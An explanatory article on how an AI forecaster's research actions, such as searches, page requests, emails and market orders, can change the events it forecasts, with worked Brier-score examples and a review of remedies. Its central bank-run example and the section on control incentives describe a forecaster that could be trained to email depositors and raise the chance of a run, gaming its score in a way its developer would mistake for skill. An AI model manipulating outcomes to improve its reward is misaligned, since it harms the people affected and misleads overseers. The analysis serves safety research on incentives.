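# How an AI forecaster's research can change the events it forecasts

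## What an AI forecaster does before it gives a probability

A tool-using forecaster is a language model that calls outside tools, such as a search engine, before it gives a probability for a future event. Start-ups sell such forecasts to hedge funds, companies and governments, and the best systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters in a tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The bots scored 0.26 points per question lower, a gap that chance could easily produce.

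Before an AI forecaster gives a probability, it takes research actions. A research action is any tool call that the model makes to learn about a question: a search, a page request, a message or a market order. Each one reaches a server, a person or a market, and may alter the event being forecast even if nobody reads the forecast. The change it causes in the event's probability is its research effect. Suppose that a model has to forecast whether a small bank will suffer a run, and it emails two hundred depositors to ask whether they plan to withdraw their money. The email prompts some of them to plan a withdrawal, which makes a run more likely. If depositors instead panicked because they had read a published forecast of a run, that would be a forecast effect. Almost nobody has measured research effects in AI forecasters directly.

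### From the question to the number

In early 2026, for example, Metaculus asked bots whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before March 15. The question comes with background, the criteria for Yes and No, and the fine print. The criteria point to a resolution source, which is the page, figure or authority that determines the answer. The obvious source for this question is the SEC's record of filings.

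The simplest bots research a question and forecast it in one pass. In the best of the bots that Metaculus runs itself, a program puts a summary of articles from the news service AskNews under the question. The model then writes down the time left before the question resolves, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No, a scenario that leads to Yes, and finally a probability.

Most forecasting agents run a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe one such system, which they built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. It starts several copies of the model on the same question, usually ten. Each copy writes its own first query, reads the results and uses them to write the next.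 Alur and colleagues write this chain as q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p, where q is the question, each E is a batch of evidence and p is the probability.

For the OpenAI question, the forecaster might first search for news of a listing. If it finds an article mentioning that the company has hired banks, it might next search for how long other companies took to file after hiring banks. A copy of the forecaster that doesn't find the article will search for something else. The copies' searches can diverge a good deal within a single run, which Alur and colleagues regard as both a weakness and a strength.

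Each of the ten copies gives a probability and its reasoning. A supervisor model then looks for points on which they disagree, such as how often events of this type happen, and sends more queries to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor rates its own confidence as high, and the plain average of the ten otherwise. Language models tend to drift towards 50% even when the evidence is fairly clear, so the system then multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, which turns 60% into about 67%. By the time the system has a forecast to publish, it has already sent all its queries.

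An AI forecaster can make many queries for a single forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a run in which FutureSearch, a commercial system, forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents (helper models with their own tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Test set-ups allow even more research. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test and training environment for forecasting agents, has a budget of 400 tool calls for each forecast.

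### How the forecast earns its score

Once the resolution source shows the outcome, the forecast gets a score, usually the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that gave the OpenAI filing 80% would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company filed in time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. A forecaster with an average above 0.25 would have done better by giving every event 50%, which always scores 0.25.

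A forecaster gets the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability it believes. If the chance of the filing is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Forecasting either 90% or 70% worsens the expected score to 0.17. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. But the proof holds the chance of the event fixed and varies only the forecast, so it does not cover a forecaster whose own actions change that chance.

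### Observing and intervening

Suppose the model finds an article in which a journalist asked OpenAI's bankers about a filing date. Journalists tend to ask when they have heard something, so the enquiry is a small piece of evidence that a filing is near. If the model sends the bankers the same enquiry, its own enquiry is not evidence of a filing, because the model would have sent it whether or not there was a rumour. But the bankers may conclude from it that outsiders expect a filing, and speed it up or delay it.

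Observing means finding a fact that the forecaster did not cause, which gives evidence about whatever did cause it. If the forecaster intervenes to bring the fact about, the fact is no longer evidence about its usual causes, but it still has its consequences (written formally with the "do" operator). Many research actions involve both. The model would learn something from the bankers' reply, but asking them the question is an intervention. Even requesting a web page both returns text and adds a line to the site's log.

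The two are easy to confuse in ordinary forecasting questions too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of someone who asks whether the economy will go down if the Democrats win an election, but really wants to know what the win would cause. A forecaster that tried to allow for the effect of its own research would face a similar causal question about its own message or order. Current systems may not be able to answer it well. According to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions.

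### What search adds to accuracy

A developer who worried that an AI forecaster's research might change the events it forecasts could take away its research tools. The forecaster would then be much less accurate, though how much less depends heavily on the questions.

Earlier studies had found no benefit from search, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to crude search methods. The researcher had the model write a few queries in advance and pasted in whatever they returned. Alur and colleagues compared that method with the adaptive loop on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, using two commercial search providers and leaving out the supervisor and the final correction. The Brier score was 0.1230 without search. With fixed queries it was 0.1217 for one provider and 0.1174 for the other, and with adaptive queries it was 0.1182 and 0.1140. Letting the model choose its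 next query therefore lowered the score by about 0.0034 with either provider.

Even large differences in forecasting skill produce small differences in score on this benchmark. The median forecast of the general public scored 0.1451, and that of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.1110. The full gain from adaptive search, 0.009, is about a quarter of that gap.

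Market prices partly explain the earlier null results. Many prompts had included the question's price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. That price already reflects a lot of news. On the ForecastBench questions that came from such markets, the model alone scored 0.116, the model with the price 0.103, the model with adaptive search and no price 0.085, and the model with both 0.075. To keep these conditions separate, Alur and colleagues blocked the sites of the largest prediction markets so that their forecaster could not look up a price itself.

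The gap between forecasting with and without search was much wider on live questions. In August 2025 the system forecast markets that were still open, again without seeing their prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. The market prices scored 0.1111. Sixty-four markets are too few to show whether the system or the market price is more accurate, but the difference of 0.26 between search and no search is unlikely to be luck.

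However, it probably overstates the value of search on an ordinary question. A market that closes within days tends to depend on very recent news, and a language model's own knowledge stops at some date. For OpenAI's o3, which Alur and colleagues tested as a baseline, that date is May 31, 2024. The ForecastBench questions began to resolve two months after that date, and the live questions more than a year after it.

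None of this measures whether research changes the events being forecast. The ForecastBench events were in the past, so no query could have changed them. In the live test, a query could in principle have changed an event, but the forecasts with and without search were for the same markets, so any change would have affected the outcome for both. Alur and colleagues mention influence on outcomes only in a footnote about predictions that change what they predict.

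Web search can also make forecasts worse. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested 10 models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for event contracts. Each model made forecasts with and without web search at five points in each market's life, from just after opening to just before closing, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. A date filter excluded pages published after each forecast point. The study used the Brier skill score, 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score), which is zero when the model does as well as the market price and positive when it does better.

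Over the whole life of the markets, search raised every model's skill score, by between 0.14 and 0.59. This means that without search, each model's Brier score was higher (worse) by an amount equal to between 14% and 59% of the market's Brier score. The gain was greatest just before closing, when there is a lot of relevant news online, at between 0.73 and 1.71. Just after opening, the change ranged from −0.08 to +0.21.

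In 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, the model did better without search. GPT-5.2's score just after opening, for example, fell from +0.125 without search to +0.085 with it. The subject mattered more than the time. Search helped all ten models on macroeconomics and sports but hurt seven on politics, where GPT-5.2 fell from −0.005, almost level with the market, to −0.484. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so any single result may be noise, but GPT-5.2's drop on politics is large enough to take seriously.

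Claude Opus 4.5 made eight or more searches in 550 of its 750 forecasts, but scored best in the forecasts with four to seven. Lee and colleagues point out that hard questions may lead to more searches. They advise rationing search by subject and capping the number of rounds. This would suit a developer who cares about research effects, since some of the queries that a forecaster sends today seem not to improve accuracy.

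### Which research actions current systems take

Search is only the mildest of the actions open to a forecaster. They differ in who is at the other end.

| Research action | Who or what receives it | Use by leading forecasters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search of an index | The search provider, which answers from stored pages | Standard |
| Live page request | The server of the site that publishes the page | Some bots, by scraping or through a browser |
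| Message | The person or organisation that it addresses | Absent from the research tools that bot makers reported |
| Market order | The exchange and, through the price, other traders | Some firms and developers, to profit from a forecast |

The entrants in Metaculus's tournaments are the best-documented AI forecasters. GreeneiBot2, which beat 172 other bots in spring 2026, uses AskNews, Perplexity's search services and GPT-5 with search, according to its maker's description as relayed by Metaculus. It also has assistants that take screenshots of the resolution links and process them with GPT-5 or with BrowserUse, a tool that lets a model operate a web browser. The bot therefore requests the pages used to resolve its questions. Metaculus also surveyed 48 bot makers, whose research methods included several search services and both static and interactive web scraping. Bots that scraped scored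 somewhat higher (r = 0.33), but the correlation was not statistically significant after correcting for the 33 features Metaculus tested.

Commercial systems also read widely. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, reports that Preseen's agent interpreted Amharic results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Such agents still sometimes fail to read pages that depend on JavaScript.

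These research steps do not include sending messages to people. The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* require each bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning, but the bot posts it with the forecast and does not use it to gather information.

Developers of AI forecasters also trade on prediction markets, sometimes in large amounts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, initially $100,000, is up 6% since June 2026, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. FutureSearch bets when its AI's probability differs from the market's, so its orders come after the forecast. They would count as research only if the system placed them to see how the price responds.

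## How the effect of research differs from the effect of a published forecast

A published forecast can change the event it describes, but only if someone reads it and reacts. An AI forecaster's research can change the event before there is a forecast to read. Machine learning researchers call forecasts that affect what they predict performative predictions, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on them. Some come true because people act on them. If a hospital's model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as when a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital and prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The usual remedies for performative prediction do little about changes caused by the research itself.

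### Two paths to the event

Here, r is the research action, o is its result, f is the stated forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the small bank example, r is the email to two hundred depositors, o is their replies, f is the stated probability of a run, and y is whether the run happens. An arrow from one letter to another means that a change in the first causes a change in the second.

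Research can affect the event by two paths. In the first, r → o → f → y, the forecaster's email (r) brings replies (o) that lead it to forecast 90% (f), a newspaper prints the number, and readers rush to the bank (y). The forecast effect is the last step of this path, f → y. The research effect is the second path, r → y, in which the email itself frightens depositors.

A full diagram must also include the bank's true financial condition, u, which affects both the replies and the chance of a run. A journalist's email to the depositors would be evidence about u, just as the journalist's enquiry to OpenAI's bankers was evidence of a filing, but the forecaster's own email is not. The notation therefore distinguishes P(y | r), the probability of a run for an observer who learns that someone sent the email, from P(y | do(r)), the probability of a run after the forecaster chooses to send it. To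 calculate the effect of do(r), one deletes every arrow into r and keeps every arrow out of it. The research effect is P(y | do(r)) − P(y), where P(y) is the probability of a run if the forecaster does no research.

Research affects events before the forecast is released, so a developer who reviews forecasts before release is too late to prevent that effect. Research can also reach different people than the forecast does. For example, a hedge fund may show a private forecast of a bank run to three traders, but if the AI emailed two hundred depositors during its research, it reached the people whose decisions determine whether there is a run.

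The effect of research is also harder to see than the effect of a published forecast. A published forecast has a date, an author and a number, so anyone can look at what happened after it came out. But when a forecaster emails a bank's customers to research whether the bank will have a run, the email looks like a customer survey. Only the forecaster's log connects it with the forecasting question, and whoever scores the forecast sees that the bank had a run but not that the forecaster had emailed its customers.

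If the developer deletes the forecast unread, it can no longer affect the depositors, but they still have the email. The effect of the research also doesn't depend on what the forecast is. Published forecasts of 10% and 90% would push depositors in opposite directions, whereas the email worries them even if the forecaster concludes that the bank is safe.

### Remedies for the forecast effect

One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody reads it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a system, called a counterfactual oracle (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions). After each answer, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and then people read its answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known.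 The reward is I × S(F, a), where F is the quantity to forecast, a is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by answering E(F | erasure), the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. It gets no extra reward for a self-fulfilling answer, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were erased before anyone saw them, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a prediction was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero when predictions were erased but not when they were public, because it still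 predicted the profits companies would have made if nobody had seen the predictions.

After an erasure, the users still want an answer. If they put the question to a second oracle, the design fails, because the first oracle's best answer will allow for how people react to the second one's answer. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) describe the same problem for two companies that each have a counterfactual oracle, where each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's forecast.

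Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI can affect the world only through its answers. A forecaster that uses tools violates that assumption because its research can affect the world before the random draw. The depositors have the email whether or not the answer is then erased, so the best answer becomes E(F | erasure, do(r)), which varies with r. The forecaster is rewarded only when its answer is erased, and in those cases it can make the event more predictable only through research.

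To cover research, the developer would also have to erase the email by stopping it before delivery, which would leave no reply to learn from. A stored copy can replace a web page, but replacing two hundred depositors would require a simulation, and the forecaster would then be learning about the simulator. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning. Adapting that design to research would require a model of how the depositors behave if nobody emails them, which is most of what the forecaster was asked to predict.

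Another remedy is to forecast what will happen given each possible reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. With distancing there are few cases, and without it there are many. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% prevents the cases and a forecast of 50% or below lets them happen. But a forecaster can correctly say what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it.

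Boeken and colleagues call the event y forecast-invariant given a reaction A if P(y | A, do(f)) = P(y | A) in every causal model under consideration. Once the reaction is known, the forecast f makes no further difference to the probability of the event. They prove that if only the causal diagram is known, a correct forecast of y given A is guaranteed to exist exactly when A blocks every path between f and y.

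The reaction to a forecast does not lie on the path r → y, so conditioning on it leaves that path open. In the bank example, A might be whether newspapers report the forecast. Even if no newspaper reports it, a run is more likely if the depositors got the email. To deal with the research effect, the forecaster would have to condition on some B for which P(y | B, do(r)) = P(y | B). B would have to cover everything the email set off, which is much more than the reactions to one published number: the depositors it alarmed, the relatives they told, and the bank managers who heard about it and raised interest rates to keep deposits.

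Nor could anyone check the forecast for the case in which the depositors never received the email, because that case can no longer occur once they have read it. Boeken and colleagues distinguish conditions that can still occur after a forecast from those that cannot, and only conditions that occur produce an outcome to score.

The forecaster could also accept that its forecast has an effect and look for an f that satisfies f = P(y | do(f)), so that the forecast is right after people have reacted to it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company with an undisturbed profit of 6 has a self-consistent prediction of 10.5, the solution to p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. That prediction is perfectly accurate, but making it raises the company's profit by 75%. Sometimes no such forecast exists, as with the distancing rule, and sometimes there are several. Hudson and Treutlein describe a trusted oracle whose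 forecast would come true whether it predicted a rising or a falling stock market, so its choice of forecast decides which way the market goes.

The forecaster has already finished its research when it solves for its forecast, f. The equation becomes f = P(y | o, do(r), do(f)), which takes the effect of the email as given. If the chance of a run after the email and the replies is 90%, and publication won't change it, then 90% is the self-consistent forecast, however much of that risk the email caused. There is no similar equation for the research, r, because an email asking a question can't be accurate or inaccurate. The forecaster could instead state one probability for the world as it is and another for a world without its research, to show readers how much it thinks its research changed the probability, but no outcome could test the second figure because the research has already happened.

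### How much of the gain in score is influence

Scoring theory usually assumes that forecasters cannot influence the events they forecast. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can do so. Without that assumption, a forecaster can improve its expected Brier score either by learning about the event or by making it easier to predict, and one can calculate how much each contributes to the improvement.

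If the chance of an event is p and the forecaster says p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Call this L(p). It is 0.25 when p is 50%, and it falls to 0 as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. Suppose that nobody reads the forecast and that the forecaster knows what effect its research has. Without research, its expected score is L(P(y)). After the research action r and the result o, it is L(P(y | o, do(r))), and the average of this over the possible results is Eₒ L(P(y | o, do(r))). The gain from research is the difference between the two. Adding and subtracting L(P(y | do(r))), the expected score after the act but before its result comes back, splits the gain:

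gain = [L(P(y)) − L(P(y | do(r)))] + [L(P(y | do(r))) − Eₒ L(P(y | o, do(r)))]

The left-hand bracket, the influence part, is how much the act itself lowered the expected score by changing the event. The right-hand bracket, the information part, is how much the result lowered it by informing the forecaster.

The influence part can be positive or negative. Moving the chance of a run from 50% to 80% gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and moving it from 80% to 50% gives −0.09. Moving it from 80% to 20% gives zero, although that would be a huge change for the bank. So the influence part measures how much the forecaster gains from changing the chance of the event, which can be very different from the size of the change.

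The information part is never negative because it equals the variance of the forecasts that the forecaster might make after seeing the result. This equality holds because L(p) = p − p² and those forecasts average to P(y | do(r)).

Now suppose the bank has a 50% chance of a run, and the forecaster can either email the depositors or search stored news articles. The email raises the chance to 80%. The replies then raise it to 90% with probability 0.75, or bring it back to 50% with probability 0.25. The search changes nothing at the bank and leads to a forecast of 70% or 30% with equal probability.

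| | Email to depositors | Search of stored articles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score without research | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected score after the act | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Expected score after the result | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Influence part | 0.09 | 0 |
| Information part | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Total gain | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Sending the email lowers the forecaster's Brier score three times as much as searching does, even though the forecaster learns less from it. Three-quarters of that reduction comes from making a run more likely. A forecaster trained only to lower its Brier score would learn to send the email, and this would look like better forecasting to its developer.

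Influence on this scale may be rare, but much smaller influence would also matter. The full gain from adaptive search in the benchmark test by Alur and colleagues was 0.009. A forecaster would gain as much from research that gave it no new information if the research moved an event's chance from 50% to 59.5%, or from 80% to 81.5%.

One outcome isn't enough to separate the two parts, because any split between them is compatible with the bank having a run or not having one. A developer could estimate the influence part by researching a random half of a set of similar questions and comparing how often the events happened in each half. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% at conventional statistical standards would take nearly 400 questions in each half, and detecting one from 80% to 81.5% would take about 11,000. The comparison would also miss effects that cancelled out because research made some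 events more likely and others less likely.

### When a forecaster has a reason to control the event

None of these numbers is needed to tell whether a forecaster might have a reason to influence an event. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams that mark one variable as the agent's decision and another as its utility, the quantity it maximises. Roughly, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if letting the decision change X and nothing else would change the agent's expected utility, for every optimal way of deciding. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility.

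The theorem covers a single decision, but an AI forecaster makes at least two, since it chooses both its research and its forecast. If it always reports its honest probability, the research is the only decision left, and the score is the utility. The research can affect the event and, through it, the score (r → y → score), so the forecaster may have an incentive to control the event. If the forecast is public, the research can also affect the event by changing what the forecaster observes and therefore what it forecasts (r → o → f → y → score). To rule out the incentive, a developer has to confine the research to stored pages, which cuts the first path, and hide the forecast, which cuts the second.

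The theorem uses only the diagram's arrows, so it doesn't compare the strengths of effects, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A page request with a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting the bank has the same diagram as the email, and only numbers like those in the table can distinguish the two. The definition also leaves out side effects. If a developer paid the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happened, the forecaster would have no incentive to cause a run, but its email would still frighten the depositors.

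Everitt and colleagues show how to remove an incentive of this kind from a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks may get more of them by making users more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that changing the users does not increase its reward.

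The equivalent for a forecaster would be to score its forecast against a model's estimate of what would have happened without the research. The model would have hindsight, but it would still have to estimate whether the bank would have had a run if nobody had sent the email, and the forecaster's score would be only as accurate as that estimate.

### Scoring rules that discourage influence

Another option is to change the scoring rule so that it doesn't reward harmful influence. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this for markets and experts in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. A prediction market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may encourage sabotage. They call a scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the principal, the person who pays for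 the forecasts, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

Adding a payment that depends only on the outcome can turn an ordinary rule into such a rule. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) does this for software projects. If a manager and a worker earn more when the forecast completion date is accurate, the manager can forecast a late date and the worker can slow down to match it. The paper adds a payment that falls as the task takes longer, by enough that they never earn more by delaying. This payment doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast is still the best one.

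In the bank example, the developer could reward the forecaster with minus its Brier score, plus a bonus of c if there is no run. If an honest forecaster puts the chance of a run at P, its expected reward is −P(1 − P) + c(1 − P). When c is at least 1, this falls steadily as P rises, so the forecaster never gains just by making a run more likely. With c = 1, the email gains the forecaster 0.09 from its influence and 0.03 from the replies, but lowers the expected bonus by 0.30. Overall, the email lowers its expected reward by 0.18, while the search still raises it by 0.04.

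But the bonus also rewards influence in the other direction. An email that reassured the depositors and cut the chance of a run from 50% to 20% would earn 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39 before anyone replied. The bank might be delighted, but an investor who wanted a forecaster that didn't affect the bank would object.

No payment based on the outcome can make a forecaster indifferent to influencing the event in both directions. If a scoring rule makes honesty strictly the best policy, the honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex curve in P, the event's probability. An outcome payment only adds a straight line to that curve, so the sum still slopes somewhere, and wherever it slopes the forecaster can gain by shifting the event's probability. The curvature also makes information valuable. If the curve were a flat line, forecasts of 70% and 30% would earn the same on average as a forecast of 50%,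 and the forecaster would have no reason to do research. A developer who scores only the forecast and the outcome therefore can't reward learning without sometimes rewarding influence.

Boeken and colleagues propose a different kind of score, which estimates the distance between the forecast f and the event's actual probability P. For a yes-or-no event, one such score is (f − y₁)(f − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes under the same conditions. Its average is (f − P)², which is zero for a forecaster that knows P, whatever P is. Influencing the event then doesn't improve the score, but neither does research that tells the forecaster more than it already knew. The score also can't be computed for something like a particular week at a bank, which happens only once.

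The timing also differs. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes earlier work by Shi and colleagues in which experts act to change the event after they have reported. A research action comes before the report, and the information it brings back can outweigh the penalty. If an email raised the chance of a run only from 50% to 55%, the rule with c = 1 would worsen the forecaster's score by 0.0475. The forecaster would still send the email if it expected the replies to improve its score by more than that.

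Shi and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned scheme with n experts requires the principal to pay on the order of n times as much as a scheme without this protection. This expense matters much less in training, where the reward is just a number, than in a market that pays out money.

Developers of AI forecasters have another advantage, because they can read the log of tool calls and penalize the forecaster for each email, whatever the outcome. In the setting that Shi and colleagues study, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) explains, the designer only observes what happens and pays accordingly. To set the right penalty, though, a developer would need to estimate the influence part.

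Competition between forecasters might also help. An expert who gives a decision-maker forecasts for each option, and is rewarded for accuracy, gains by steering the decision-maker towards the more predictable option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that this incentive disappears if several experts compete in a zero-sum game, where one expert's gain is another's loss.

This would work for research only if the competitors knew about each other's actions. Suppose two forecasters each earn the difference between their Brier scores, and one of them emails the depositors. If the rival knows about the email, it forecasts 80% and expects a score of 0.16, against the sender's 0.13. The email's influence on the outcome then gives the sender no advantage, and the sender gains only the 0.03 that comes from reading the replies. If the rival doesn't know, it stays at 50% and expects a score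 of 0.25, so the sender gains 0.12.

### Forecasters that misread their own actions

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows its own effect, and it will misjudge the event if it ignores that effect. Suppose it emails the depositors but still puts the chance of a run at 50% until the replies arrive. In the example above, worrying replies are 2.25 times as likely if there will be a run as if there won't, and calm replies are a quarter as likely. The forecaster will therefore forecast 69% after worrying replies and 20% after calm ones, when the right answers are 90% and 50%. Its expected score is about 0.185, which is worse than the 0.13 it would get by accounting for its effect.

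It is still better than the 0.21 from the search. A forecaster that doesn't know its email affects anyone would score better by sending it, so training could favour the email without the model planning to cause a run. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the forecaster not knowing its own effects, whether that ignorance comes from training that ignores consequences or from the model's design.

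*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post presented as preliminary brainstorming, proposes a design of this type. The system would build a model of the world without marking any part of it as the system itself, so it could not work out how to manipulate anyone. A commenter objected that predicting the world often requires knowing that you affect it, and that nobody could tell in advance whether a given system would lack this knowledge. The objection is stronger for a forecaster with tools than for the system in the post, which only reads data and answers queries.

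A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and treat its own action as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens in sequence models, which include language models. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks at random. But in everything it has learned from, whoever opened box 1 found a prize there. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that it has picked the right box, even though the correct probability is still one half.

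The mistake is to use P(θ | a) in place of P(θ | do(a)), where θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice of box. After the model sees what happened, o, the two ways of updating are:

- own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. The calculation should include this term when the expert acts but must omit it when the model acts, because the model didn't have access to the value of θ.

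Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines over twenty rounds. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled mostly on a worse machine. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

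A language model learns from text in which people's questions reveal some of what they know. Someone who searches for "is this bank insolvent" has often heard a rumour. If such a search is 1.5 times as likely before a bank run as otherwise, a forecaster that writes the query itself and then treats it as evidence will raise its probability of a run from 50% to 60% before any results arrive. If it counts five such queries as independent evidence, it will reach 88% without having learned anything about the bank.

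It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations are informative about the hidden facts, and good search results would usually outweigh whatever the query suggested. They note that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, normally handles those actions correctly. A forecaster trained that way with its tools may be less prone to the mistake than one trained only to imitate text. Their simulations used simple games, so they do not measure the error in a language model with a search engine.

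A forecaster that treats its action as an intervention must still account for the action's consequences. Ortega and colleagues point out that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If someone puts the prize in the chosen box after the model chooses, the choice determines where the prize is. Searching for the bank's accounts from last year is like choosing a box that has already been filled, because the search can't change the accounts. The email to depositors comes before they decide whether to withdraw, so it can change what they do. A forecaster that treats both actions as only gathering evidence will miss the email's effect, so it needs to know before every tool call whether the call could change what it is forecasting.

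## Search queries and page requests

On most questions, an AI forecaster's searches and page requests have a negligible effect on the outcome. No number of searches will change a central bank's interest rate, a football score or a hurricane's path, because they don't reach anyone or anything that affects the outcome. The exceptions are questions that resolve based on a web counter, questions about people who watch for signs of interest, and questions about a website itself.

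### What a query and a page request leave behind

Suppose a model forecasting a run on the small bank searches for the bank's name with the word "insolvent". The search provider receives the words, the time and the account that sent them. It answers from its index, a store of pages it collected earlier, so the query doesn't reach the bank's website. Only the provider and anyone who gets data from it can know what the model searched for.

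The model then opens the bank's page of savings rates. To fetch the page, its software sends the bank's server a standard message called a GET request. The request usually includes a "user agent", a line of text that names the software. The server logs the time, the page, the sender's network address and the user agent.

A large site may answer a page request from a cache, a store of temporary copies close to the reader. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does this. The data centre nearest the reader keeps copies of pages that people have requested recently. A request for any other page goes on to a core data centre. That request costs Wikimedia much more to serve, and it leaves a new copy of the page in the nearer data centre.

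If the model's software only downloads text, only the site has a record of the visit. If the software controls a browser that runs the page's scripts, those scripts may also send data about the visit to an analytics company and request adverts, so an advertiser may pay for an advert that no person saw.

| Who gets a record | What it contains | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search provider | The words of the query, the time and the account | Include the query in published search trends |
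| Staff of the bank's website | The page, the time, the network address and the user agent | Notice unusual interest, block the visitor or prepare a statement |
| Analytics companies and advertisers, if scripts run | A page view, often with an identifier for the browser | Pay for the view or choose later adverts |
| The public, if the site publishes its counts | A total that includes the visit | Treat the total as evidence, or resolve a question with it |

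The bank's staff may not realise that the visitor was a program. Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) report in *Shy Guys* that bots make roughly half of all web requests and that a growing number disguise themselves. They propose detecting bots from ordinary server logs, using the user agent and requests for the favicon, the small icon that a browser shows beside a page's title. A bank that doesn't make such checks could count an AI forecaster as a customer interested in its savings rates.

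### Why a "safe" request can still have effects

HTTP, the set of rules for web traffic, classes GET as a "safe" method. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines this to mean that a client using the method asks only to read something and does not ask the server to change anything. In an example from the technical publisher O'Reilly, clicking a shop's purchase button instead sends a POST request, and the shop charges the customer's card.

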